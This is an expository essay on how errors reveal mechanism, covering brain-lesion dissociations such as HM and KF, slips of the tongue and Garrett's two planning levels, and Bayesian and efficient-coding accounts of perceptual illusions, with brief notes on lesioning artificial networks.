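# Errors and dissociations as evidence about mechanism, from cognitive neuropsychology to artificial networks

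## What is inferred from errors, and how did the practice begin?

Cognitive neuropsychology is the study of people with brain injuries to learn how the uninjured mind works. It is part of a wider practice in psychology of inferring a mechanism from its failures. Psychologists have drawn conclusions about speech from slips of the tongue, about vision from illusions, and about memory from patients who could repeat a string of digits but not learn anything new. In recent decades, researchers have tried the same inferences on artificial networks, which are computer models made of many simple connected units that learn a task from examples.

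Failures are useful because success can hide how a system works. Simon (1996) points out in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that systems with very different interiors can do the same job in the same surroundings, and one of his examples is a weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock. While both keep good time, a person who sees only their faces cannot tell which is which. Suppose someone lays both clocks on their backs and one stops. The stopped clock is probably the weight-driven one, because its weight has to hang to drive it. A battery clock with a loose contact might stop too, but the failure has still narrowed the possibilities, which a year of correct timekeeping would not have done.

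Simon cautions that a psychologist who studies errors learns mainly about the part of the system that failed. Similarly, when a motor is switched to reverse faster than it can respond, its behaviour reveals something about its construction, but mainly about whichever part sets the limit.

Some of the errors come from healthy people. A speaker who asks for the pepper when they want the salt has replaced one word with another of related meaning, and a person who sees two equal lines as unequal is making a mistake that most people make. The form of these errors is the evidence, so researchers ask why the speaker said that particular wrong word and why that particular line looked longer.

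Brain damage produces errors too, often much stranger ones. In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described GR, a man with a missile wound to the left side of the brain, who read "daughter" aloud as "sister" and "guilty" as "hangman". The leading theory at the time was that readers turn print into sound and then get the meaning from the sound. The philosopher Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010) that GR's errors were hard to reconcile with this theory, because "hangman" shares no sounds with "guilty". GR had not sounded the word out, yet he had clearly understood some of its meaning.

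Patients also provide another kind of evidence, in which the form of the errors hardly matters. A psychologist gives a patient two tasks, finds that the patient is impaired on only one, and asks what that task requires that the other does not. Most of the field's methodological disputes are about this comparison.

### The diagram-makers and Lashley's doubts

Some of the earliest systematic evidence came from brain damage, or lesions, that experimenters caused on purpose. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens cut out chosen parts of animals' brains, a procedure known as ablation. Serendip Studio, an educational website, credits him with being the first to show by experiment that different parts of the brain have different functions. For instance, he traced the coordination of movement to the cerebellum.

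Neurologists studying human patients had to wait for accident or disease to damage the brain, and then for an autopsy to show where. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient who had lost nearly all his speech, and he later attributed articulate language to a fold of the left frontal lobe. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described a different aphasia (a language impairment caused by brain damage) that mainly affected the understanding of speech. He also predicted what would happen if disease cut a connection between language centres.

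Ludwig Lichtheim, another German physician, turned this into a diagram in 1885, which Smith (2002) describes in *Lecturer's Précis*. Centre A stores the sounds of words, centre M stores the movements for saying them, and centre B handles concepts. Speech comes in at A and goes out from M, and each centre is linked to the other two. If the link between A and M is cut, the patient should still understand speech, through A and B, and still be able to talk, through B and M, but will have trouble repeating what someone else says. This is conduction aphasia, the disorder that Wernicke had predicted. If the link between B and M is cut instead, the patient should be able to repeat words but struggle to put their own thoughts into speech. Smith lists eight places where damage could occur, each with its own syndrome.

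This early work already contains much of the later method. The researcher diagrams the components and their connections, removes a component or connection, predicts which abilities would be lost and which spared, and looks for a patient with that pattern.

The diagrams soon drew criticism, including from Sigmund Freud, then a neurologist, in an 1891 monograph on aphasia. According to Henderson (1992), in *Sigmund Freud and the diagram-maker school of aphasiology*, Freud rejected the idea of separate functions within the language regions of the left hemisphere, and thought the classic syndromes were artefacts of lesions that also reached deeper pathways not directly involved with language. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, which summarises a 1988 book by the British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, mentions more practical problems. It reports that neurologists often failed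 to find the damage where the diagram required it, that their psychological concepts were too crude to describe patients' errors, and that many claims rested on a few unusual cases. Psychologists later lost interest in inner components of any kind with the rise of behaviourism.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley raised a deeper doubt with experiments on rats. He taught the animals a habit, destroyed part of the cortex, and measured how much of the habit remained. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, Lashley (1930) reported that the habit of telling bright from dark depended on only one area, the visual cortex. But damage to any part of the cortex weakened the habit of running a maze, and equal amounts of damage did equal harm wherever they occurred. Lashley called these ideas equipotentiality and mass action. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* defines equipotentiality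 as the capacity of an intact part to take over the functions of a destroyed one, and mass action as the rule that a complex function declines with the total amount of tissue lost.

Lashley found that blinding a trained rat did not disturb its maze habit, but destroying the visual cortex did, even in rats that had been blind while they learned the maze. So the visual cortex was contributing something to the habit other than sight. This gave Lashley an answer, at least for vision, to the objection that a maze calls on so many abilities that damage anywhere is bound to remove one of them.

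Lashley's other finding complicates inferences from lost and surviving abilities. Rats with lesions of more than 15 per cent of the cortex were seriously impaired in a complex maze, but rats could lose as much as half the cortex and still run a simpler maze as well as before. Monkeys with frontal or parietal damage could still open simple puzzle boxes, but failed when a colleague of Lashley's put the same latches together on one box. In such cases a single area may well serve both tasks, with the harder task failing first. An observer who saw only the scores could easily conclude that each task depended on a separate area. Lashley was also sceptical about the human evidence, because early students of aphasia had found many sharply distinct types using crude tests, and better tests had made the distinctions less clear.

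### From regions of the brain to components of the mind

In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber, a German-born American psychologist, proposed a way round Lashley's warning. His example started from the finding that damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage spared the ability to tell things apart by touch, that would not show that the temporal lobes are specifically visual. As Davies recounts, Teuber saw that both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with the visual one more vulnerable to damage, much as the complex maze was more vulnerable than the simple one.

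Teuber wanted a second lesion, at a different site, with the opposite effect. He called the combined pattern a double dissociation. One patient performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II, while the patient with the second lesion shows the reverse. The second patient rules out the explanation that Task II is just more easily impaired, because then nobody should do poorly on Task I and normally on Task II. Teuber wrote of "conclusive proof", but other researchers were disputing that description by 1968.

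He was asking about places in the brain. Most of the researchers who revived the diagrams in the 1960s were asking about the functional architecture of the mind, meaning its processing components and the connections between them, described by what they do rather than where they lie. They therefore defined a double dissociation as Teuber did, but without requiring different lesion sites. They regarded their new field, cognitive neuropsychology, as a branch of cognitive psychology, and by the end of the 1980s it had its own journal and textbook.

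Cognitive neuropsychologists call the components modules, meaning that each works somewhat independently of the others and that damage can affect it separately. Davies compares them to the units of a stereo system, each of which contributes to the whole. They need not have all the properties that the philosopher Jerry Fodor listed in 1983, when he gave the word a stricter meaning.

Neuropsychologists call two impairments in the same patient an association. Associations are poor evidence about the mind, although looking for them is an obvious approach if modules can fail separately. In Gerstmann syndrome, the standard example, patients had trouble with calculation, telling left from right and other seemingly unrelated tasks. Psychologists speculated about what these abilities might share, but then found patients who had some of the symptoms without the others. According to *Discovery Problem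 and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, the abilities appeared to have little in common except neighbouring places in the brain, so one injury tended to impair them all.

Shallice therefore gave priority to dissociations. In a dissociation, a patient does very badly on one task and normally, or at least very much better, on another. One clear case remains valid evidence no matter how many other patients fail both tasks. But a single dissociation is still open to Lashley's objection about difficulty, so researchers looked for pairs of dissociations.

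### HM and KF

The most famous pair comes from the study of memory. HM was a young American with epilepsy so severe that he could not work. On 1 September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) called the operation "frankly experimental". The seizures became less disabling, but HM could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom. Later he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving, and half an hour after a lunch he could not remember having eaten.

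The psychologist Brenda Milner tested HM in April 1955, and he gave the date as March 1953. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale where the average is about 100. In one part of that scale, the examiner reads out pairs of words, then later gives the first word of each pair and asks for the second. HM scored zero on the hard pairs and low on the easy ones, and practice did not help.

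Yet he could retain a little material for a short time. Scoville and Milner noted that their three worst-affected patients, including HM, could keep a three-digit number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted them, but lost it as soon as their attention shifted. On the digit span test, which involves repeating a string of digits immediately after hearing it, HM managed six digits forwards and five backwards, which is within the normal range. *Fractionation of human memory* describes the same pattern in other severely amnesic patients, who have a normal digit span and recall the last few words of a list normally but the earlier ones very poorly.

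KF had the opposite trouble after a motorcycle accident at 17 damaged the left side of his brain, towards the back. Warrington and Shallice tested him at 28 and reported the results in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (1969). He could always repeat one spoken digit, but he got only 12 of 20 pairs right, 6 of 20 strings of three, and one string of four.

A poor digit span can have causes other than poor memory, and much of the report is about ruling them out. KF is unlikely to have misheard the digits, because when he listened to a long list at one item a second and tapped whenever a chosen digit came up, he caught all 20 targets and made only one false tap. Trouble speaking is also an unlikely cause, because he did hardly better when he pointed to the digits on a card instead of saying them, getting 15 of 20 pairs right and none of the strings of three.

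KF's learning, however, was normal. He scored 14.5 on the same word-pair test that HM had failed, close to the average of 15.72 for his age group. He learned a list of ten spoken words in 7 trials, compared with an average of 9 for a control group, and still knew seven of the words two months later. Warrington and Shallice compared these results with earlier findings on amnesic patients and claimed a double dissociation within memory.

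Together, HM and KF rule out the simplest candidate model, in which one memory system does everything. That model could explain HM alone if lasting learning demanded more of the system than repeating digits did, and so failed first. It could explain KF alone if repeating digits demanded more, but it can't explain both patients because these two assumptions contradict each other.

The dominant model of the 1960s had two stores in a row. Information entered a short-term store, and only from there could it pass into long-term memory. HM fits this model, because damage to the second store, or to the passage into it, would leave the first working. KF contradicts it, because a person whose short-term store has all but failed should learn badly, and KF learned about as well as anyone. Shallice later recalled that when Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this reading of the case, he told her it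 was theoretically impossible. Baddeley and Hitch (1974) called the work on KF the "most devastating evidence" against the idea that the short-term store was a crucial working memory.

Together, the two patients are evidence against a single memory system, and KF is evidence against two stores arranged in series. That leaves a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words. These conclusions assume that brain damage removes components without adding new ones.

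A defender of the old model could still argue that KF's span was two, not zero, and that even this small capacity might be enough for learning. This is hard to rule out completely. But KF heard the ten words at one a second, and if learning depended on how much the short-term store could hold, so large a reduction should have impaired it. KF did much better with digits that he saw, getting 19 of 20 pairs right, and Warrington and Shallice suggested that there might be a separate short-term store for visual material. The case is therefore evidence against the short-term store for speech being the gateway to long-term memory, but it leaves open whether learning needs some other temporary store. *Phonological loop as a buffer store* mentions a range of later patients with a similar deficit, apparently normal long-term memory and few problems in daily life.

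The rival models in this dispute were all diagrams of boxes and arrows, which leave out how each box works. The American psychologist Mark Seidenberg complained in 1988 that one could not tell whether the proposed mechanism would produce the patients' results. One response was to build models that run on a computer, among them connectionist networks, in which simple units pass signals along connections of adjustable strength, or weight. The network learns a task by changing its weights over many examples, and the designer need not give each task its own box. Researchers can then lesion the network by deleting units or connections, and test it as they would test a patient. With present-day artificial networks they more often speak of ablation, Flourens's old word, by which they mean switching off or replacing a part to see how the behaviour changes. *Functional localization and double dissociations*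 (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) describes the use of computational models to examine assumptions, such as modularity, that lesion studies often make without stating them. Researchers can also look inside a damaged network to check their inferences, which they could not do with KF's memory.

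## What do slips of the tongue show about how speech is planned?

HM and KF had lasting injuries, so any conclusion about normal memory drawn from them depends on assumptions about what those injuries did. Slips of the tongue don't require such assumptions, because healthy people make them too, roughly once in every thousand words. But researchers cannot cause slips in ordinary conversation and have to notice them when they happen.

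The Viennese philologist Rudolf Meringer began collecting slips systematically in the 1890s, noting each speaker's birth date, education, health and tiredness. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, left such details out of her own records. She gathered more than 600 slips, some of them from friends and colleagues, and used them to ask how people must plan speech for these particular errors to be possible.

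### Units that move

Speech is a nearly continuous stream of sound, but slips of the tongue break it at definite points. A speaker who meant to say "keep a tape" said "teep a cape", swapping two consonants and leaving the rest of the phrase unchanged. Fromkin inferred that the planning system must at some point treat k and t as separate items, because otherwise they could not move separately. The t of "tape" was also already available when the speaker began the word "keep", so planning had reached at least that far ahead.

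Other slips help show how large the units are. When "fish grotto" became "frish gotto", the r moved without the g, so speakers must assemble the cluster gr from two consonants. The ch sound in "pinch" begins like a t and ends like sh, but the speaker who turned "pinch hit" into "pinch hitch" copied it whole. Fromkin found no slip in which half of it moved alone, and concluded that ch is a single unit for speakers of English.

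Some units seem to be smaller than a consonant. One speaker turned "clear blue sky" into "glear plue sky". Exchanging whole consonants would have given "blear clue sky", and the intended phrase contains no g or p to move. K differs from g only in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, as p does from b. The speaker apparently exchanged the voicing and left the rest of each consonant in place. Fromkin explained 32 of the slips she collected by the movement of such features, and acknowledged that such slips were rare compared with errors in larger units. Many ordinary substitutions are ambiguous, since someone who says "documendation" may have replaced the whole t or only changed its voicing.

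It is less clear whether speakers plan in syllables. When one consonant replaces another in a slip, both nearly always come from the same position in their syllables, either first or final. Fromkin took this as evidence that speakers do plan in syllables. Merrill Garrett, a psychologist at MIT, replied that position within the word, together with the rule that consonants replace only consonants, would explain the pattern equally well.

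### Garrett's two levels

Garrett (1975), in *The Analysis of Sentence Production*, used about 3,400 errors that he and a colleague had collected, mostly over three and a half years. He was more interested in what limited the movement of units than in which units could move. He concentrated on exchanges because two items that swap places must have been available at the same time.

Some of the exchanges involved whole words, as in "I broke a dinghy in the stay yesterday". Others involved only sounds, as in "nife lite" for "night life". Garrett also found 46 errors called stranding errors, such as "She's already trunked two packs", in which "pack" and "trunk" changed places but their endings stayed in place. The counts below exclude 18 sound exchanges within single words.

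| | Whole words | Stranding errors | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between words | 97 | 46 | 119 |
| Both words in the same grammatical class | 84 | 16 | 23 |
| Exchange crosses a clause boundary | 17 | 4 | 9 |

When whole words changed places, they nearly always belonged to the same grammatical class, such as two nouns or two verbs. This was true of all 17 exchanges that crossed from one clause to another. Grammatical class had little effect on which words exchanged sounds. Sounds also moved over shorter distances than words did. Among exchanges with at least one word in between, 48 of the 97 word exchanges spanned two words or more, compared with 11 of the 67 sound exchanges. Of the 119 sound exchanges, 85 happened within a single phrase, usually between a noun and a word attached to it. The words that changed places typically came from different phrases and played similar roles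 in them.

Garrett assumed that two items are liable to swap when the planning system is handling both at once and represents them similarly. If so, a single planning process should put the same limits on word swaps and sound swaps. Since the limits differ, he proposed two levels of planning. At the functional level, the speaker has chosen words and given them grammatical roles, over a stretch that can exceed one clause, but has not yet put them in order. Two distant nouns can swap at this level because they have the same word class and similar roles. At the positional level, the speaker is putting the words in their final order and their sounds are available, so sounds tend to swap between words that are close together.

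Stranding errors suggested how the positional level is organized. They involve whole words but, like sound exchanges, cross grammatical classes and span short distances. The stranded pieces are mostly grammatical endings such as the plural and the past tense, and Garrett found no errors in which two such endings changed places. He proposed that the speaker first prepares a frame for the phrase, containing the endings and small grammatical words, and then inserts the nouns, verbs and adjectives. In "trunked two packs" the frame was right, but "trunk" and "pack" went into each other's slots.

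Another slip shows that some decisions come later still. A speaker who intended "an aunt's money" said "a money's aunt". The nouns changed places, the possessive ending stayed in its slot, and the article changed from "an" to "a" to suit the word that now followed it, so the speaker must have settled its form after the exchange. Garrett had about 20 errors that called for this adjustment, and the speaker made it every time. Fromkin inferred from similar errors that the choice between "a" and "an" comes after sounds have moved but before the speaker pronounces them. The choice must follow a rule specific to the article, because English speakers have no general difficulty with one vowel after another, as in "America is".

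This ordering counts against the idea that slips arise during articulation. The psychologist Donald MacKay had suggested that some sounds intrude because the motor commands for stressed syllables are more active than others, and 92 per cent of Garrett's sound exchanges did involve two stressed syllables. But if the muscles were already receiving their commands when the error occurred, it would be too late to adjust the article. People also report slips when they recite tongue twisters silently.

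In most of the word substitutions Garrett studied, the speaker said the opposite of the intended word, as in "At low speeds it's too light" for "too heavy". But when two words swapped places in a sentence, he saw no sign that they were related in meaning. He therefore placed substitutions at the point where the speaker turns a message into words.

For single words, most researchers now accept a similar division into two steps. Lexical selection is the choice of a word for its meaning and grammar, and phonological encoding is the retrieval and ordering of its sounds. Saying "dog" for "cat" could be a failure of the first step, and saying "cap" a failure of the second. Tip-of-the-tongue states also support this division. A speaker in one may know a noun's grammatical gender without being able to produce its sounds, as one would expect if the first step had succeeded but not the second.

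### Leaks between the stages

If the two steps were completely separate, a word's sound would not affect whether the speaker chose it, and sound errors would be no more likely when they formed real words. Garrett thought his collection fit the second prediction, because its sound errors produced nonwords as often as words.

However, an equal split between words and nonwords can still reflect a bias, because most random combinations of sounds are not words. If chance alone would produce real words in, say, a third of errors, then half is too many. Dell and Reich, in *Stages in sentence production*, found that sound errors did create words more often than chance would predict, a tendency called lexical bias. They also found that substituted words often resembled the intended word in both meaning and sound, and suggested that information can "leak" between stages.

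Joe Biden made a slip of this mixed kind as vice-president when he called the pope the "president". Both words name the holder of a powerful office, and both begin with p. One example is weak evidence, since some words with related meanings will share sounds by chance. But Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim report in *Word Production* that several analyses of natural slips and picture-naming errors found more of this overlap than chance would produce.

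In 1986 Gary Dell proposed a model that produces both effects. It is a connectionist network with units for words and for sounds, in which activation spreads along the connections in both directions. A later version, limited to single words, starts from the word's meaning, and researchers have also fitted it to the naming errors of people with aphasia. When a speaker wants to say "cat", the meaning activates the unit for "cat" most strongly, but it also partly activates "dog" and "rat", which share some of that meaning. The unit for "cat" activates its three sounds before the choice of word is final, and the sounds pass some activation back to every word that contains them. "Rat" therefore receives activation from both meaning and sound, while "dog" receives it only from meaning. The network selects the most active word, usually "cat", but if random variation causes an error, "rat" is more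 likely to be selected than it would be from its meaning alone.

Lexical bias arises in a similar way during phonological encoding. If the sounds of "darn" become active by mistake when the speaker means "barn", they activate the word unit for "darn", which then strengthens the same sounds. A nonword has no word unit to strengthen its sounds. The model keeps Garrett's order, selecting a word and then its sounds, but each selection can influence the other.

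Experiments on correct speech now provide good support for part of this account. In 1998 Peterson and Savoy asked people to name pictures, but on some trials a printed word followed the picture and people read it aloud instead. After seeing a picture of a couch, people were quicker to read "count", which begins like "couch". They were also quicker to read "soda", which begins like "sofa", although they almost always called the object a couch. The speed-up appeared when the printed word came 150 milliseconds after the picture, but not at 50 milliseconds. The sounds of "sofa" had evidently become active although the speakers were not going to say it. This is evidence that activation runs ahead from words to sounds, a process called cascading, but not that it also flows back from sounds to words.

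### Feedback or a monitor?

In 1975, Bernard Baars, Michael Motley and Donald MacKay found a way to produce slips on demand. Bencini (2025) describes the procedure in *Speech Errors in Language Production*. People silently read a series of word pairs such as "dog bone", "dust ball" and "dead bug", in which the first word begins with d and the second with b. Then they see "barn door", which reverses the consonants, and must immediately say it aloud. Some of them say "darn bore". The experimenter can compare how often such slips occur with how often people slip on pairs that would become nonwords if the consonants were swapped. Slips that made real words were more frequent, so lexical bias is not just a product of which errors people notice in conversation.

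Baars and colleagues attributed the bias to speakers checking what they are about to say, rather than to feedback. They proposed that this check stops some errors before they are spoken. If speakers check whether each item is a word, they would catch more nonwords, and real words would be overrepresented among the remaining errors, even if both kinds had been equally common to begin with.

The psychologists Willem Levelt, Ardi Roelofs and Antje Meyer adopted this explanation to defend a strictly staged model. In their account, the monitor can also explain mixed errors. When a speaker intends "cat", the monitor easily detects that "dog" is wrong but is more likely to miss "rat", because it sounds similar. Mixed errors would therefore survive more often even if sound had no influence on lexical selection. The three psychologists also questioned how much weight slips should carry, arguing that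 a model's ultimate test was normal speech and not its "infrequent derailments".

The two explanations predict different effects of context. Feedback runs automatically along existing connections, so it should favour real words whatever else is on the list. A monitor could change its criterion, since rejecting an utterance for not being a word would make little sense in a list of only nonwords. Corley, Hartsuiker and Martensen, in *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors*, note that participants in the 1975 study appeared to suppress nonword errors only when real words were present, which favours the monitor explanation. In a paper subtitled "A Related Beply", they set out to test this again.

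When the same researchers published their experiments in 2005, they confirmed that context alters the bias but explained the effect differently. In lists of nonwords, real-word errors became less common, which would not happen if a monitor simply stopped nonwords. They concluded that feedback produces an underlying bias towards real words, and that a monitor with an adjustable criterion then removes errors that do not suit the context. Putting speakers under time pressure is unlikely to separate the effects of feedback and monitoring, because activation needs time to travel back from sounds to words and a monitor needs time to check for errors.

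Dell and colleagues accept that monitoring causes at least some of the lexical bias, and describe the role of automatic feedback as still controversial. They add that such a monitor also has to compare planned sounds with knowledge about words. On either account, information about sounds affects which words and nonwords a speaker says. It is unresolved whether this happens while the speaker is retrieving the word or only in a check afterwards.

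### What the listeners missed

All the early collections depended on someone hearing an error and writing it down. Fromkin was sure that many slips went unheard. To guard against her own "desire" to hear certain kinds, she compared her collection with a smaller set of tape-recorded errors. If a type was missing from the recordings, she accepted it only when other listeners had heard the error or the speaker had corrected it. Garrett admitted that he rarely noticed a wrong vowel unless two vowels had changed places, and that he and his closest colleagues had made a large share of the errors.

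Listeners also correct what they hear. Someone who hears a sound midway between k and t will probably write down one or the other, and may replace an impossible combination of consonants with a possible one. This is a particular problem for the rule that slips obey the sound patterns of the speaker's language, since the listener knows those patterns too. Garrett's own collection contained no slips that began a word with an illegal consonant cluster, but he found one in a set of recorded television and radio bloopers, where a speaker had said "sforks and sfoons".

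Recordings of muscle activity and tongue movement have confirmed that some errors are partial. In 1990 Mowrey and MacKay recorded speakers' muscle activity during tongue twisters and argued that many errors were too slight to hear. In 2007 Louis Goldstein and colleagues tracked the tongue as people repeated phrases like "cop top", and found that speakers sometimes made the movements for k and t at the same time. A slip that sounds like a clean exchange may therefore be a blend of two consonants. This weakens the evidence that sounds always move whole, but the intruding movement still belongs to a particular consonant nearby, so speakers may still plan speech as separate sounds. Partial errors also fit the idea of cascading, if a partly active sound can affect articulation before the speaker has finished choosing between sounds.

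Audio recordings let researchers replay doubtful passages and classify errors by stricter rules, and Bencini credits them with making collections of speech errors much better. Using errors from recordings, Alderete and Tupper reported in 2018 that slips overwhelmingly follow the sound patterns of the language, but break them more often than older collections had suggested. Fromkin had claimed that slips do not produce impermissible sequences, but these results point to only a strong tendency to avoid them.

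Listener bias is a less likely explanation for the contrast between word exchanges and sound exchanges. Garrett and his colleague heard both kinds of error, so bias could create the difference only if they missed sound exchanges between distant nouns while catching word exchanges between them. They are also unlikely to have imagined an error like "a dinghy in the stay".

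## What do visual illusions show about perception in brains and artificial networks?

Visual illusions are easier to study than slips of the tongue, because nearly everyone makes the same mistake about the same picture, and experimenters can produce it on demand and measure its size. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, a disc surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical disc surrounded by small ones. The more influential view of such mistakes is that the visual system works well but has poor evidence, rather than that some part of it works badly.

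### Perception as a best guess

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that seeing involves unconscious inference. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so the image alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The visual system must also use what it has learned about objects. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, points out that the eyes cannot signal some of the properties that matter most for behaviour, such as whether something is hard, hot or poisonous. He called perceptions hypotheses because they go beyond what the senses supply.

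On this view, an illusion occurs when a normally reliable assumption is false. Gregory's best-known example was a hollow mask. Seen from behind, it appears to bulge outwards like a real face, even to people who know that it is hollow. Almost every face they have seen was convex, so the guess is reasonable but wrong. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Unconscious Inference*, knowing the truth does not help because visual inference has its own store of knowledge about objects, and conscious thought can examine the result but not influence the processing.

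Almost any illusion would look reasonable given a suitable assumption, so to test the idea, researchers have to specify what the visual system assumes, how uncertain its measurements are and how it combines its assumptions with those measurements.

### Motion illusions and the slow-speed prior

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, did this for motion illusions. A pattern with low contrast, meaning that its light and dark parts differ only slightly, appears to move more slowly than the same pattern at high contrast. This may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

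Their model makes two main assumptions: the visual system's measurements are noisy, and slow motion is more common than fast motion. Bayes' rule combines them. It makes the probability of a speed, given a measurement, proportional to the probability of getting that measurement at that speed, multiplied by the probability of the speed before any measurement. The second of these is called the prior. If both follow a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve, the best estimate is a weighted average:

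estimate = (P × m + M × μ) / (P + M)

Here m is the measured speed and M is the variance of the measurement, which grows with noise. The prior has mean μ and variance P. Suppose an object moves at a speed of 10 and the measurement is correct, while the prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. At high contrast, M might be 1, and the estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 8. At low contrast, M might be 4, and the estimate for the same speed drops to (4 × 10 + 4 × 0) / 8 = 5, because the prior counts for more when the measurement is less reliable.

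Both estimates are too low, so it may seem odd to call them optimal. But the formula sacrifices accuracy for fast objects to gain accuracy for slow ones, which are more common. With a measurement variance of 4, relying on the measurement alone would give an average squared error of 4, while the weighted average reduces it to 2. This holds only if speeds in the world really follow the prior. (These numbers make the arithmetic easy, but a speed of 10 would be extremely rare under such a narrow prior.)

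The model also explains some errors of direction. When an edge passes behind a small window, a viewer can detect only its motion at right angles to its length, because sliding the edge along its length changes nothing in the window. The visual system starts from many such windows, so it has to combine the motions of several edges to work out where an object is going. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both.

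Earlier theories needed one rule for the thin, faint rhombus and another for the rest. In the model of Weiss and colleagues, each edge is compatible with a range of velocities. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they rule out nearly the same velocities and leave a wide range open, especially at low contrast. The prior favours slow velocities, and the slow velocities in that range are diagonal. The edges of a fat rhombus differ more in direction, so they leave a narrower range.

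The model has one adjustable number, the ratio between the noise and the width of the prior. Weiss and colleagues set it by hand for each experiment but kept it the same across conditions within each one. No setting would have made the model predict that people judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint ones more accurately than clear ones, so the data could have contradicted it. By adjusting only this number, Weiss and colleagues reproduced the general pattern of six sets of published results. In a commentary, the vision scientist Geisler wrote that human vision might be closer to optimal than researchers had believed. However, Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior.

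### Does the prior explain too much?

A slow-speed prior can only make things look slower. But in 1982 Peter Thompson reported that low-contrast stripes look faster when more than about eight of them pass a given point each second. Weiss and colleagues discounted this finding because Thompson and a colleague had later failed to reproduce it with a stricter method. Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2005) then confirmed it in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*.

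Later experiments still give conflicting results on whether low contrast makes fast-moving stripes look faster. Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, asked five people to compare moving stripes at 10 and 70 per cent contrast. On the brighter display, the low-contrast stripes looked slower at rates up to eight per second and faster at 16. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, used stripes of the same width, at rates up to 24 per second, and found almost no such reversal in six people. The somewhat different contrasts used in the two studies do not obviously explain the conflict.

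Hassan and Hammett favour a model without a prior, in which perceived speed depends on the ratio of activity in two channels, one more sensitive to slow changes and the other to fast ones. Lowering the contrast affects the slow channel proportionately less when the motion is slow, so the motion looks slower, and affects the fast channel proportionately less when the motion is fast, so it looks faster. The model also predicts that the switch from looking slower to looking faster occurs at a lower speed on a dimmer display, which Hassan and Hammett observed.

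Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli noted in 2006 that their Bayesian model could fit the reversal if the prior rose again at high speeds. It probably could, but if researchers are free to give the prior whatever shape the results require, the results cannot count against the model. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis criticised such explanations as "Bayesian just-so stories".

The best answer to this charge is to measure the prior separately. In 2011 Ahna Girshick and colleagues estimated people's prior for the orientation of lines from their errors, then measured the orientations of edges in photographs. The two distributions were similar, and both peaked at horizontal and vertical. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also estimated each person's prior for speed from their judgements, but the Bayesian model missed part of the pattern. It fitted better when they combined it with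 the two-channel model.

The Bayesian explanation also assumes that low-contrast motion is noisier and so harder to measure, but the people in Hassan and Hammett's experiment detected differences in speed about equally well at both contrasts. *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, a conference poster by Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), describes another test. The researchers showed people a high-contrast and a low-contrast pattern and varied the speed of one. If contrast affects only the noise, it should not matter which pattern varies, because the noise from both enters the comparison either way. But people needed a larger difference in speed when the low-contrast pattern varied. Yu and colleagues suggest that low contrast weakens the visual system's response to a change in speed, which could make motion look slower without any prior.

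### The size-weight illusion

Some illusions go in the opposite direction from the one a prior would predict. When someone lifts two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. This illusion involves lifting as well as looking, but it has become a standard test of the Bayesian approach. Large objects are usually heavier than small ones. Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, reports a correlation of 0.67 between log mass and log volume among everyday liftable objects. A weighted average of the felt weight and the expected weight would therefore make the larger object feel heavier.

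Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, replied that people also infer the objects' relative densities. In their model, a person considers three possibilities: that the objects are equally dense, that the smaller one is denser and heavier, or that it is less dense and much lighter. When the objects clearly differ in size but weigh the same, the second possibility is judged most probable and shifts the estimate towards "smaller is heavier".

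Another reply starts from efficient coding, the idea that the nervous system represents common values more precisely than rare ones because its capacity is limited. Wei and Stocker (2015), in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts*, showed that this can push perception away from the prior. Suppose someone lifts a large box that is unusually light for its size. The nervous system represents typical weights for such a box precisely and lighter weights more coarsely, so the signal from the hand is compatible with a wider range of weights on the light side than on the heavy side. Averaging over the whole range gives an estimate that is too light. A small box of the same weight is unusually heavy for its size, so the range extends further on the heavy side and the box feels too heavy.

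Bays fitted this model to the judgements of 30 people who had lifted pairs of cubes, and it closely reproduced the size of the illusion. But the fit needed a much broader prior than one based on everyday objects. On the logarithmic scale, the spread of weights expected for a given size was 3.22 in the typical fitted prior, compared with 0.361 in the sample of real objects. The sample is therefore better evidence for the direction of the illusion than for the fitted prior.

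The larger theory is also flexible about the direction of errors. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases* describes a series of studies in which efficient coding and Bayesian estimation together predict errors towards the prior in some cases and away from it in others. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) reports that both kinds also emerge in a trained network. Because the theory allows both directions, it is testable only if researchers can say beforehand which to expect.

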